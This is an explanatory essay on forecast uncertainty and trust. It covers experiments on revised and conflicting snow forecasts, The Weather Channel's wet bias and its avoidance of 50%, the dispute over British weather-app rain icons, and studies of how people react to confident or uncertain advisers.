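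Forecasters can also reveal uncertainty by revising a forecast. Some hesitate to do so, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has treated consistency as good practice. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) describes a case from western Washington in October 2016. Forecasters warned on a Wednesday of destructive winds that Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly receding, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. The storm shrank and moved further offshore, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

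Their three experiments used the school-closure task with 24 decisions and fictional forecast providers such as "TruWeather". Some forecasts stayed the same from Monday to Tuesday and others changed by an inch or two. In the trials they analysed, the Tuesday forecast was either exactly right or wrong by two inches, and a two-inch error always led to the wrong decision if followed.

Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021), in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, instead showed students two providers' forecasts side by side. The 2023 experiment used realistic forecasts that changed by up to eight inches, adapted from records of a February 2017 snowstorm in the eastern United States.

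| Experiment | Students analysed | Effect of error on trust | Effect of a changed or conflicting forecast on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), first | 363 | Down 0.79 standard deviations | Down 0.24 standard deviations |
| Second | 162 | Down 0.69 | Down 0.34 |
| Third | 158 | Down 0.79 | Down 0.61 |
| Su and colleagues | 349 | Down 1.1 points out of 6 | No significant overall effect once the outcome was known |
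| Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) | 398 | Odds of a lower rating up 15% per inch of error | Odds of a lower rating down about 8% per inch of change |

Errors reduced trust more than revisions did in all of these experiments. Forecasters often have to choose between correcting a forecast and letting a wrong one stand. In the first two experiments of 2020, students trusted a forecast that changed and proved right more than one that stayed the same and proved wrong. In the third, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

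It is harder to say whether revision itself does harm, because it lowered trust in 2020 and raised it in 2023. The 2023 forecasts differed in two ways that may explain this. Most of the revisions were upwards, and in 72% of those cases more snow fell than the revised forecast predicted, so students who expected the trend to continue were usually right. Only 31% of the revisions crossed the six-inch threshold, whereas all of them did in the third 2020 experiment, where revision reduced trust the most. People may not mind a change from 8 inches to 10 because, unlike a change from 5 to 7, it doesn't reverse what they should do. Burgeno and Joslyn caution that the gain in trust may be specific to forecasts like the ones they used.

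Students also took revisions as a sign of uncertainty. In 2023, each inch of change widened the range of snowfall they thought possible by 0.62 inches. In the second experiment of 2020, when Tuesday's forecast was for a safe 4 inches, students closed schools 23% of the time if the forecast had changed since Monday and 9% if it hadn't. In all of the revision experiments, their own estimates depended at least seven times as much on the later forecast as on the earlier one.

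Disagreement between providers had similar effects. Students in the experiment by Su and colleagues trusted conflicting forecasts slightly less, were less confident in their own decisions and closed schools more often before they knew the outcome. The loss of trust mostly disappeared once they learned how much snow had fallen. When a provider's forecast was wrong, students trusted it slightly more if the other provider had disagreed (2.49 against 2.31), even though the other provider had then been exactly right, apparently because the conflict had prepared them for an error.

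### Why the odds might raise trust

Joslyn and her colleagues suggest two reasons. After a miss, a forecast that gives the odds may seem less wrong, because the forecaster had allowed for that outcome. It may also seem more honest before the outcome is known, because people already know that forecasts are uncertain.

The 2023 experiment offers some support for the first reason. Each inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by 17% for students who saw only single-value forecasts, and by 13% for those who also saw the chance of six inches. A five-inch error therefore multiplied those odds by 2.2 without the probabilities and by 1.8 with them. Seeing the probabilities reduced the loss of trust, but most of the loss remained. Students who saw them also gained more trust from revisions.

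Students in the snowfall experiment rated their trust both before and after they saw how much snow fell. Including probabilities in the forecast cut the odds of a lower trust rating by 35% before the outcome and by 20% after it. If probabilities helped only by excusing misses, we would expect a larger effect after the outcome. But students had already seen many misses when they gave most of the "before" ratings, so it is hard to tell whether the probabilities excused those misses or made the forecaster seem honest. A cleaner test would use the first rating, before any feedback, and ask directly whether the forecaster seemed honest.

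A simpler explanation is that students who saw the odds may have given higher ratings because the forecast was more useful to them, without thinking the forecaster any more candid. Students rated how much they trusted the forecast to help them make their decision, and this group got the same single value as everyone else plus the chance of the exact event that would make them lose points. This could also explain why the result differs from the studies of official statistics in which a range slightly lowered trust in the number, since a range around the unemployment figure gives most readers nothing to act on.

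The size of the gain is also uncertain. In the 2023 experiment, average trust after the outcome was 3.99 with odds and 3.82 without, on a six-point scale. The difference is about an eighth of a standard deviation, far less than in the first salting experiment. The safest conclusion is that the odds did not reduce trust in any of these experiments and often raised it.

### How far the results reach

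The participants were all psychology students at one university, with an average age of about 19. The findings about their decisions probably generalise better than those about their trust ratings. Burgeno and Joslyn cite work by Grounds and Joslyn in which a broader group used odds about as well as students did. In an experiment LeClerc describes, Zimbabwean farmers with little formal schooling chose between maize and millet, then spun a wheel that gave known chances of a wet or dry year. Their choices improved over several rounds. But that experiment tested how people use probabilities, and better decisions don't necessarily bring more trust.

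These experiments mostly measure trust in the number, which Burgeno and Joslyn call calculative trust. It depends on how well forecasts have performed, unlike relational trust, which depends on what people think of a forecaster's intentions. In their 2020 experiments, each provider kept its name for a block of six consecutive decisions. If students had held revisions against the provider, their trust should have declined over those decisions, but it did so in only one block.

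Students also could not punish a forecaster by switching to another. Each student saw forecasts either with odds or without them, so nobody had to choose between a provider who gave a 40% chance and one who simply predicted 5 inches.

Ripberger and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, began a "living" systematic review, which researchers update as new studies appear, and identified more than 300 items. Advice on how to present probabilities can therefore draw on much more than one laboratory's work, but most of the evidence on trust described here comes from Joslyn's group. Research on risk communication in general also has gaps. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, found that most of them concerned health and that they leaned towards studies from North America and Europe.

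*Decisions With Uncertainty*, an article in Current Directions in Psychological Science, concludes that numerical odds increase trust and improve precautions, but only if they are expressed in a way that suits the decision and how people think. The odds in the experiments suited the decision unusually well, because students who had to act at six inches saw the chance of six inches. But an ordinary forecast of the chance of rain is of limited use to someone worried about a flood.

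Finally, the odds have to be right. In the first 2020 experiment, half the students saw chances of between 30% and 60%, but six inches or more of snow fell half the time regardless of the percentage. These odds had no significant effect on trust. Students could hardly have noticed the error, since they saw each percentage only about four times among the forecasts that counted. The odds may not have helped because they contained no information about which days were dangerous. For the 2023 experiment, Burgeno and Joslyn adjusted some of the second-day probabilities to roughly match how often the snow fell.

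## Why forecasts overstate rain: the wet bias and its causes

When The Weather Channel, an American cable network with a popular website, forecast a small chance of rain in the mid-2000s, it rained far less often than predicted. Meteorologists call this error a wet bias. The usual explanation is that viewers forgive a wrong forecast of rain but resent a wrong forecast of sun, so forecasters overstate the chance of rain for fear of their audience. The records only partly support this explanation.

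### The Weather Channel's forecasts, 2004 to 2006

Bickel and Kim collected 169,163 forecasts from the channel's website, copying them every day from November 2004 to January 2006. The forecasts covered 42 American places and were made from the same day to nine days ahead. Each gave the chance of rain or snow between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m.

When the channel gave a same-day chance of rain between 40% and 90%, it rained about as often as forecast. But when the channel gave a chance of 20%, it rained only 5.5% of the time. It gave that figure on 4,930 occasions, more often than any other. Forecasts of 30% were also too high, and were no better than quoting the base rate. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23.2%, and it rained 18.0% of the time. The gap was 8.6 percentage points from April to September and 2.9 points in the rest of the year.

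An error of this size could cost people money. Suppose a builder can pay $100 to cover fresh concrete or risk $1,000 of rain damage. Under the cost-loss rule, covering is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 10%, so the builder covers the concrete whenever the forecast is 20%. Over 100 such days, covering would cost $10,000. Leaving the concrete uncovered would cost about $5,500, because it would rain on only five or six of those days.

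The same-day figures may overstate the bias. Bickel and Kim collected the forecasts late in the morning and counted only rain that fell afterward, which in the eastern states meant after 11 a.m. If the channel had not fully lowered its figures to allow for the hours already gone, its forecasts would look more biased than they were. Next-day forecasts don't have this problem, and they were still 3.4 points too high on average.

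Forecasts for more than six days ahead were poor in a different way. The channel's meteorologists rarely edited them, and the computers tended to produce chances of 0% or 60%. Whatever chance the channel gave for nine days ahead, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time. Its forecasts for eight and nine days ahead had worse Brier scores than forecasts that repeated the base rate every day.

### The missing 50%

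The channel also avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain, and there is direct evidence that it did so with its audience in mind. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) reports that the channel deliberately avoided 50% because it believed users would take it as a lack of knowledge. But it rained on only about a fifth of the days in these records, so a 50% chance meant that rain was unusually likely, as it did for forecaster C.

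The writer Nate Silver made the practice widely known in 2012. *Tut tut tut looks like rain* (Sharp, 2012) quotes his account that the channel rounded 50% up to 60% or down to 40% because an even chance might seem "wishy-washy". The counts in Bickel and Kim's paper suggest that it did this mainly at longer range. A 50% chance appeared 909 times in same-day forecasts, more often than 40% or 60%, but only 95 times in forecasts for eight days ahead, where 60% appeared 4,082 times.

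So a forecaster hid its uncertainty because it feared looking ignorant, and this made its forecasts worse. Neither paper tested whether the fear was justified, which would have required a survey of how viewers react to a 50% chance of rain.

### A larger record with less bias

The 2011 study covered almost 13 million forecasts for 734 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. It compared The Weather Channel with the National Weather Service and with CustomWeather, a company that supplies forecasts to media and other businesses. Across all lead times, the channel's average forecast was now slightly too dry, by 0.8 points from October to March and 1.2 points from April to September.

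The table gives the average forecast minus the actual frequency of rain, in percentage points, so positive figures mean a wet bias.

| Forecasts | October–March | April–September |
|---|---|---|
| The Weather Channel 2004–06, same day | +2.9 | +8.6 |
| The Weather Channel 2004–06, one day ahead | +1.4 | +6.4 |
| The Weather Channel 2008–10, one day ahead | +3.2 | +0.6 |
| The Weather Channel 2008–10, three days ahead | −2.0 | −2.6 |
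| The Weather Channel 2008–10, seven days ahead | −5.0 | −4.3 |
| The Weather Channel 2008–10, eight days ahead | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| National Weather Service 2008–10, one day ahead | −1.7 | −3.0 |
| National Weather Service 2008–10, three days ahead | −5.0 | −6.0 |
| CustomWeather 2008–10, one day ahead | −3.0 | −6.4 |

Although the average was near zero, the channel's forecasts were still not well calibrated, because they were too wet at some lead times and too dry at others. For instance, when the channel gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time. The second study left out same-day forecasts, so it doesn't show whether it still rained only about 5% of the time when the channel gave a same-day chance of 20%.

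The National Weather Service had a dry bias, but part of it came from how Bickel and colleagues read its website. The site didn't display a chance of 0% and usually didn't display 10% either. The researchers counted every blank as 0% because they thought most users would. If the site left half of all days blank and it rained on 5% of those days, the blanks alone would make the average forecast 2.5 percentage points too low. The Service also seemed to round down, so that 40% covered everything from 40% to 50%.

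In 2008–10, the National Weather Service's average was further from the record than the channel's at two and three days ahead, and the largest bias in the study was a dry one by a commercial provider. These figures don't fit the usual contrast between a neutral public service and commercial forecasters who exaggerate rain. The Daily Omnivore's *Wet Bias* (2014), for example, describes commercial forecasts as biased and the Service's as unbiased. The Service did make better forecasts overall. From October to March, its next-day forecasts had a Brier score 47% better than the base rate, compared with 42% for the channel.

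### Local television

Accounts of the wet bias often add that local television stations exaggerate rain even more. One source of this claim is a home project in northwest Missouri. According to The World, a fifth-grader named Stefanie Eggleston had a school assignment to record the temperature and rainfall for a week. She and her father went on to record the 10 p.m. news on all the local networks for seven months and note the forecasts. Seven months of forecasts from a few stations in one area are weak evidence about American television as a whole.

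*Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997), a more formal study, found the opposite, a dry bias, in forecasts for Oklahoma City from January 1994 to March 1995. Two media outlets gave numerical chances of rain for the next seven days. Both forecast a 0% chance too often, and it rained on about 12% of those occasions. One outlet's forecasts for seven days ahead were close to useless, since it rained slightly more often after a forecast of 0% (20.0%) than after one of 20% (18.8%).

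That study is also small, covering two outlets in one city, and Brooks and colleagues could only check numerical forecasts. Other outlets showed a cloud with raindrops or said things like "kind of crummy", which nobody can score. A wet bias could be common in such forecasts without appearing in any record. Brooks and colleagues also cite Driscoll (1988), which covered a few American sites and found that television forecasters' chances of rain were about as accurate as the National Weather Service's. Overall, there is no good evidence that local stations as a group overstate or understate the chance of rain.

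### Do viewers resent unexpected rain more?

In *The weatherman is not a moron*, Curry (2012) quotes Silver's explanation of the wet bias. Silver wrote that people don't mind when a forecaster predicts rain and the day turns out nice, but when it rains unexpectedly, they blame the forecaster for ruining their picnic. He also quoted Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, who said that if the forecasts were objective and had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble".

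A simple model shows what this explanation predicts. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how viewers score forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is $p$ and announces $r$. Viewers penalise the squared error, as in the Brier score, but they multiply the penalty by $a$ if it rains and by $b$ if it stays dry. The expected penalty is

$$a\,p(1-r)^2 + b\,(1-p)r^2.$$

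Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives the announcement with the lowest expected penalty:

$$r = \frac{ap}{ap + b(1-p)}.$$

If $a = b$, this reduces to $r = p$, and the forecaster does best by being honest. Written as odds, the formula becomes

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{a}{b} \times \frac{p}{1-p},$$

so a forecaster who wants to please these viewers multiplies the honest odds by $a/b$, whatever the chance of rain.

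The Weather Channel said 20% when the real chance was 5.5%. In odds, that is 0.25 instead of 0.058, so viewers would have to mind a missed rain about 4.3 times as much as a false alarm. The same ratio should have distorted the higher forecasts too. A true 60% would become about 87%, and on days when the channel said 60%, it would rain only about a quarter of the time. The actual record looks quite different:

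| Same-day forecast | How often it should rain if $a/b$ is 4.3 | How often it rained, 2004–06 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 40% | 13% | Close to 40% |
| 60% | 26% | Close to 60% |
| 80% | 48% | Close to 80% |

The channel made hundreds of forecasts at each of these levels, enough for Bickel and Kim's test to detect a gap of about five points. So a constant resentment of missed rain can't explain the pattern.

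A modified version of the explanation fits the record better. According to The Daily Omnivore's summary, Silver argues that viewers may hear a low chance of rain as no chance, and then get upset when it rains. Suppose they hear anything below 20% as "dry". A forecaster who believes the chance is 5% can then avoid some anger by saying 20%, while one who believes it is 60% gains nothing by exaggerating. This version predicts inflated forecasts when the chance of rain is low and honest ones when it is higher, as in the record.

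But it doesn't explain why forecasters gave a 0% chance of rain so often. A forecaster who feared unexpected rain would avoid 0% above all, because if it then rained, the forecast would be clearly wrong. The channel gave a same-day chance of 0% on 4,316 occasions, a quarter of the total, and it rained on some of them. The two Oklahoma City outlets also overused 0%.

People do sometimes mind false alarms. In the road-salting experiments, students trusted a computer aid slightly more when it gave fewer of them. But those students paid for each unnecessary precaution, whereas someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day loses very little.

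### The editing tool

Bickel and Kim suggest a more mundane cause, the software that the channel's meteorologists used to correct computer forecasts. The meteorologists changed the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the chance of rain itself. An algorithm then adjusted the underlying numbers just enough to fit the new description. The algorithm counted a day as dry if the chance of rain was 29% or lower.

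Suppose the computer gives a 45% chance of rain and describes the day as "isolated thunder". The meteorologist expects it to stay dry and changes the description to "partly cloudy". The algorithm lowers the chance only far enough to match the new description, to 29%, which the website rounds to 30%. The meteorologist may have thought the chance was 5%, but had no way of saying so.

This would explain why the errors were at the bottom of the scale, where the tool treated very different chances as nearly the same. It could also explain why the channel gave a 10% chance less often than 0% or 20%. Bickel and Kim offer it as a possible cause but did not test the software.

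Changes over time also favour a cause inside the channel. Between the two studies, the bias in next-day forecasts fell from 6.4 points to 0.6 for April to September, but rose from 1.4 to 3.2 in the colder months. Viewers' annoyance at unexpected rain is unlikely to have changed that much in four years, whereas software and procedures often do. But the second study covered many more places, which could account for some of the difference.

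In 2004–06 the bias was larger in the warmer months, which fits both explanations. Rain can spoil more outdoor plans in those months, but scattered thunderstorms are also more common then and may have led meteorologists to edit more forecasts.

Both explanations rely on Bruce Rose, who told Bickel and Kim how the channel made its forecasts and told Silver that an unbiased forecast would mean trouble. They could both be true. The software may have created the bias, and the channel may have been slow to fix it because forecasts that leaned wet brought few complaints. In that case the meteorologists passed Murphy's test of honesty by reporting what they believed, and the software biased the published forecast. Comparing forecasts with outcomes can't distinguish this from deliberate exaggeration.

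These findings are probably a poor guide to the channel's current forecasts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why weather apps’ forecasts are so varied* reports that the channel uses an AI-driven system that combines many weather models, with meteorologists as a backstop.

### Rain in British weather apps

More recent figures come from the University of Reading, where meteorologist Rob Thompson and PhD student Rosie Mammatt compare the Met Office and BBC Weather apps with measurements from the university's observatory. Which? reports that the apps' forecasts made rain more likely than not 17% of the time on average, while it rained 12% of the time. Saga's *How the weather forecast really works* says it rained 10–12% of the time. The comparison seems to have started in October 2024. *App Forecast Comparison* (Thompson, 2024) traces the idea to "a very small study" for a newspaper article.

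Perfectly calibrated forecasts could produce these figures, so they don't prove a wet bias. Suppose an app gives a 60% chance of rain 17% of the time and a chance of about 2% the rest of the time. If both probabilities are accurate, it will rain after 60% of the first group of forecasts and 2% of the second, or about 12% of the time overall. The app would have called rain likely more often than it rained, even though none of its probabilities were too high.

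Still, it is suspicious when forecasts call rain likely more often than it falls. The gap often runs the other way, because some rain falls when the stated chance is low. In 2004–06 even The Weather Channel gave a same-day chance above 50% only 11% of the time, while it rained 18% of the time. The Reading team would need to show how often it rained after each stated percentage to settle whether the forecasts overstated the chance of rain.

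The location may matter too. According to Which?, apps divide the country into large grid squares and may show rain if a downpour is likely anywhere in the square. A single observatory will therefore often stay dry even when the app is right about the area. Both services have also been changing. The Met Office upgraded its forecasting system in 2026, partly to show rain and snow more realistically. The BBC, which has used forecasts from the Dutch company MeteoGroup since 2018, has announced a new partnership with the Met Office.

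A separate Reading test, which ranked The Weather Channel first and BBC Weather last among five apps, is even weaker evidence about bias. It lasted two weeks, around the end of August, and covered only Reading and the Welsh town of Narberth, according to ForecastWatch's *Most Accurate Weather App Identified (Sort-of)*. The apps lost points for showing the wrong symbol and for each degree of temperature error, so the scores don't measure the accuracy of the percentages.

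### The campaign against rain icons

In March 2026 more than 80 British visitor attractions complained to the Met Office about how weather apps show rain. They objected to apps that summarise a whole day with one rain cloud, which can make a mostly dry day look like a washout. Chester Zoo, which led the campaign, said the group was not disputing the accuracy of the forecasts. The attractions asked for apps to use separate icons for day and night, add short written summaries such as "showers early, brighter later", and show how much of the day would be dry.

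The Met Office's rule for choosing the icon is more careful than the complaint implies. Museums Association's *Met Office responds to visitor attraction concerns about weather app* explains that the app counts each hour between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. twice and every other hour once, making 36 slots. The app shows a rain icon if the chance of rain is at least 50% in 13 or more slots. The 12 night hours fill only 12 slots, so a wet night can't produce a rain icon if the day is dry. A single shower at 6 a.m., the example given by the zoo's chief operating officer, would fill only two slots. However, the zoo said the problem was worse in other companies' apps, and Which? found that some apps, including BBC Weather, show a rain cloud for the day even when the chance of rain is 50% or lower.

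The Met Office icon can still mislead. Seven daytime hours, each with a 50% chance of rain, fill 14 slots, which is enough for a rain cloud. On average only three and a half of those hours will be wet, and if they all depend on whether one band of rain arrives, there is an even chance that the whole day stays dry. The rule can also understate rain. If rain is certain from noon to 6 p.m. and unlikely otherwise, those hours fill only 12 slots, so the app doesn't show a rain icon. Both errors can happen even when the hourly percentages are perfectly calibrated, because the rule reduces them to a single yes or no.

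### What the icons cost

The campaign's best-known figure, a loss of up to £137,000 in a day, is hypothetical. Titherington (2026), in *Misleading rain icons could cause big losses for UK venues*, explains that Chester Zoo would lose this much if visits fell by 30% on the August bank holiday Monday. That implies a normal income of about £457,000 on one of the best days of the year, so the figure is a poor guide to losses on an ordinary day. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Should Venues Push Back on "Misleading" Weather Forecasts?*, reports that attractions believe the icons cost them hundreds of thousands of pounds a year.

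The 30% figure has a better basis. Navigate, a consultancy that works with more than 50 attractions and helped organise the campaign, says visits fall by around 30% on average when an unfavourable icon appears. But days with a rain icon also tend to be wetter, and many families would stay at home in the rain whatever their phones showed, so the figure combines the effect of the icon with the effect of the weather. Some attractions say attendance drops even when their opening hours stay dry. That better isolates the icon's effect, though a grey morning that looks like rain can also put people off.

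A fall in visits to one attraction also overstates the loss to the economy, because some families will come on another day and others will go to a museum instead. The Museums Association acknowledges that indoor attractions may benefit from a forecast of rain.

### Whose displeasure counts

Silver's viewers would push forecasters to overstate the chance of rain, and the British attractions would push them to understate it. A family caught in unexpected rain blames the forecaster, but a zoo has already sold the tickets by then. When a forecast of rain turns out wrong, the zoo has lost sales, while a family that stayed at home may never know it could have gone out. In the model above, viewers who mind a missed rain 4.3 times as much as a false alarm would have the forecaster report a 5.5% chance of rain as 20%, and an audience with the opposite preference would have 20% reported as 5.5%.

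The attractions have not asked for anything like that. Most of their proposals would give people more detail about when rain is likely, so families could decide how much risk to accept. But other users have different interests. A farmer or an event organiser may care more about a wet afternoon that the icon fails to show than about a shower that it exaggerates. The Met Office told the Museums Association that it would consider the attractions' points and balance them against the needs of other sectors, and urged people to check the hourly forecast.

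Feedback also reaches forecasters unevenly. The Met Office says user feedback shaped its refreshed app at every stage. People who got wet know the forecast was wrong and can complain, while people who stayed at home because the forecast showed a rain cloud may never find out that the zoo was dry. Before the campaign, the Met Office may therefore have heard less about false alarms than about missed rain, even if false alarms did as much harm. An organised group of businesses with attendance records can help correct this imbalance, but it primarily represents the businesses' interests.

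On 13 July 2026 the Met Office, BBC Weather and government officials met at Chester Zoo with representatives of the attractions. The Met Office's *Weather intelligence has the power to help people plan great days out* reports that the groups agreed to work together and share data. It mentions possible improvements to the app's content but doesn't commit the Met Office to changing the icon. Navigate's marketing director said that combining visitor data with weather expertise could build "a stronger evidence base".

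The icon rule can be used to separate the effect of the icon from that of the weather. Days with 12 rainy slots and days with 13 have almost the same forecast, but only days with 13 get a rain cloud. If attendance is much lower on days just above the cutoff, the icon is probably responsible. If it is about the same, most of the 30% comes from the weather.

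## Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

The Weather Channel avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it thought users would take that number as a sign of ignorance. Psychologists have tested this kind of concern in experiments on advice, where they can change how sure the adviser sounds while keeping the forecast the same. The results seem to conflict. In some experiments people prefer overconfident advisers, while in others they like advisers who give odds at least as much as those who claim certainty.

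### When confidence is worth following

The confidence heuristic (taking confidence as a sign of knowledge) works well if confident speakers do know more. Suppose confident speakers are right 80% of the time and unsure ones 60%, and one of each disagree about a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the chance that only the confident one is right is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance that only the unsure one is right is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Since they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the confident speaker has a 0.32/0.44, or about 73%, chance of being right. A listener who knows nothing else about them should believe the confident one.

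Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that in several earlier experiments advisers expressed whatever confidence they felt, and the more confident ones were often more accurate, so people who followed them may have been behaving sensibly. But the link between confidence and accuracy can be weak, and other people can break it. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a police officer might once have shown a witness a lineup made up only of suspects. If the witness hesitantly picked one, the officer might say that this was clearly the right choice. By the trial, the witness would honestly feel sure, and the jury could not know where the confidence came from.

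### The appeal of extreme forecasts

Price and Stone (2004) coined the term "confidence heuristic" in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three.

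According to Sah and colleagues, both advisers leaned the same way on every stock, but the overconfident one added 15 percentage points. If the other adviser gave a 65% chance of a rise, the overconfident one gave 80%, so both were right about the same 18 of the 24 stocks. In the third experiment, an adviser's confidence still affected how many stocks students thought the adviser had got right.

A simplified version shows why the overconfident adviser can look better. Suppose the moderate adviser always gives a 75% chance to the outcome he expects, and the extreme adviser always gives it 90%. Both are right 18 times out of 24. Their Brier scores are

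$$\frac{18(0.25)^2 + 6(0.75)^2}{24} \approx 0.19 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{18(0.10)^2 + 6(0.90)^2}{24} = 0.21.$$

The moderate adviser is better overall, because each of the extreme adviser's six misses counts heavily against them. But someone who judges the advisers one stock at a time will find that the extreme adviser's forecast is closer to the outcome on 18 of the 24 stocks.

In *Why is p = .90 better than p = .70?* (2001), Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen similarly argued that people like high probabilities because these separate the possible outcomes more sharply. People know what to plan for when the chance of rain is 90%, but a 60% chance leaves them nearly as undecided as before. On this view, people may prefer the 90% forecast because it is more useful, even if they don't think the forecaster knows more. Price and Stone accepted this as another possible explanation of their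 results.

Preferring the more extreme adviser is reasonable when that adviser knows more, but the one in these experiments had no extra knowledge to justify the extra 15 points.

### "I am not sure" and "a 57% chance"

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons suspected that earlier research had mixed up how sure the adviser sounds with how certain the advice is. Their 2018 paper, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who predicted things such as sports results, temperatures and stock prices.

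In the first six studies, people recruited online predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games, and could earn more money for correct predictions. For each game they got advice from a different person. The advice was always good because the researchers took it from well-calibrated betting markets. Some advisers said that the Chicago Cubs would win, and others gave the Cubs a 57% chance. Some advice of each kind began with "I am not sure, but". Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was, and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

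The table combines results from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and a blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), which quotes the paper study by study.

| What the adviser said | Rating |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but…" | Lower than without these words |
| "I am very confident that…" | Higher than without these words |
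| "There is a 57% chance" of a Cubs win | Higher than a flat prediction |
| "There is about a 57% chance" | Higher than a flat prediction |
| "I am 57% confident" | Same as a flat prediction |
| The Cubs are "more likely" to win | No lower than a flat prediction |
| The teams will score between 197 and 217 points | No lower than a single figure |
| The Cubs "will probably win" | Lower than a flat prediction |

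People rated advisers lower for expressing self-doubt but not for stating odds. When they made their own predictions, they were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice. In the last two studies, when people chose between an adviser who made a definite prediction and one who gave an approximate chance, more than 80% chose the one who gave the chance, whichever adviser came first.

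The flat predictions may have been an unusually weak comparison. Baseball fans know that nobody can be sure who will win a game, so an adviser who says that the Cubs will win is either exaggerating or leaving something out. People may be less suspicious of certainty when they think an expert ought to know the answer, as with a diagnosis or a factual question to an AI assistant. Participants also could not see how any one adviser did over time.

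The first-person wordings are harder to explain. Lohre found that people rate speakers as less competent when they express uncertainty in the first person, which suggests that "I am 57% confident" should be penalized too. Participants rated it below "there is a 57% chance", but no worse than a prediction stated without uncertainty. The number may have helped, because an adviser who says 57% has at least worked something out, while "I am not sure" could mean that the adviser barely knows the sport.

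Participants disliked it when advisers who otherwise sounded confident added "probably", the one exception among the ways of making the advice itself uncertain. Vagueness alone doesn't explain this, because "more likely" could also mean a 55% chance or a 90% chance, and participants didn't mind it. "Will probably win" may sound like a flat prediction that the adviser has backed away from, whereas "more likely to win" sounds like a comparison of the teams. The studies did not test this explanation.

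An older experiment suggests that wording can make a forecaster seem more accurate even when it implies a lower probability of what then happened. In a lecture, Teigen (2025) described telling people about two forecasters, one who said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 and one who said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds thought the second forecaster meant a higher probability. He then told another group that the price had reached $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right. Two-thirds chose the first. "Possible" draws attention to the event happening, while "not quite certain" draws attention to it not happening. "I am not sure" could hurt an adviser in a similar way, by drawing attention to the chance that the adviser is wrong.

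Listeners also use an adviser's doubt to judge how hard a question is. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) found that when the evidence was clear but the adviser was unsure, people often became less confident in their own answer, even if the adviser agreed with it. The effect was most consistent when they had been much more confident than an expert adviser. In five other experiments, though, people paid little attention to whether an adviser's wording suited the kind of uncertainty involved. If that is typical, listeners may make little allowance for an adviser who says "I'm not sure" about something nobody could know.

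### An interval around the best guess

Gaertig and Simmons, in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), measured whether people would bet on advice, which ratings don't show. Their 12 studies had 17,615 participants, who first made their own numerical predictions and then saw those of a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. Others also saw a confidence interval, in this case a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In most of the studies, participants then chose for each game whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's, and earned a bonus if the one they submitted was close.

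| Study | What people predicted | Chose the adviser's figure, best guess only | With an interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basketball | 32.3% | 35.4% |
| 2 | Basketball | 18.7% | 25.0%* |
| 3 | Basketball, one choice for all games | 10.4% | 17.5%* |
| 4 | Baseball | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| 5 | Baseball | 39.6% | 40.5% |
| 6 | Baseball, random advice | 31.1% | 35.4%* |
| 7 | Baseball, good or random advice | 30.1% | 32.4% |
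| 8 | American football | 35.3% | 39.1%* |
| 9 | American football | 30.4% | 33.1%* |
| 12 | Other people's preferences | 34.8% | 40.6%* or 40.8%* |

*Statistically significant difference from the best guess alone.

Studies 10 and 11 measured how far people moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final prediction} - \text{initial prediction}}{\text{adviser's prediction} - \text{initial prediction}}.$$

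A weight of 0 means that someone ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. In Study 11, in July 2020, people predicted how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by August 1. Someone who first guessed 170,000, saw a model's figure of 146,000 and settled on 158,000 would have a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 with the best guess alone and 0.52 with an interval. The football study found a smaller difference, 0.30 against 0.32, which was not significant.

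The effect was small, about 3 percentage points in the sports studies, but it was in the same direction in 11 of the 12 studies. People's preference for their own judgment mattered much more. In most of the studies they rejected the adviser's figure more than half the time, even though the good advice was more accurate on average than their own guesses.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons why an interval might persuade people. An adviser who admits that the future is uncertain may be more believable. The interval also lets people check their own guess, and someone whose guess falls outside it may switch.

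The extra persuasion sometimes increased overreliance on bad advice. In Study 6 the advice was random and people's own guesses were better, but adding an interval raised the share who took the advice from 31.1% to 35.4%. In Study 7, where some people got good advice and others got random advice, there was no sign that the interval's effect depended on the quality of the advice. It also did not depend on whether people had seen the adviser's past results. A forecaster with a worthless method could therefore gain some influence by adding a range to each number.

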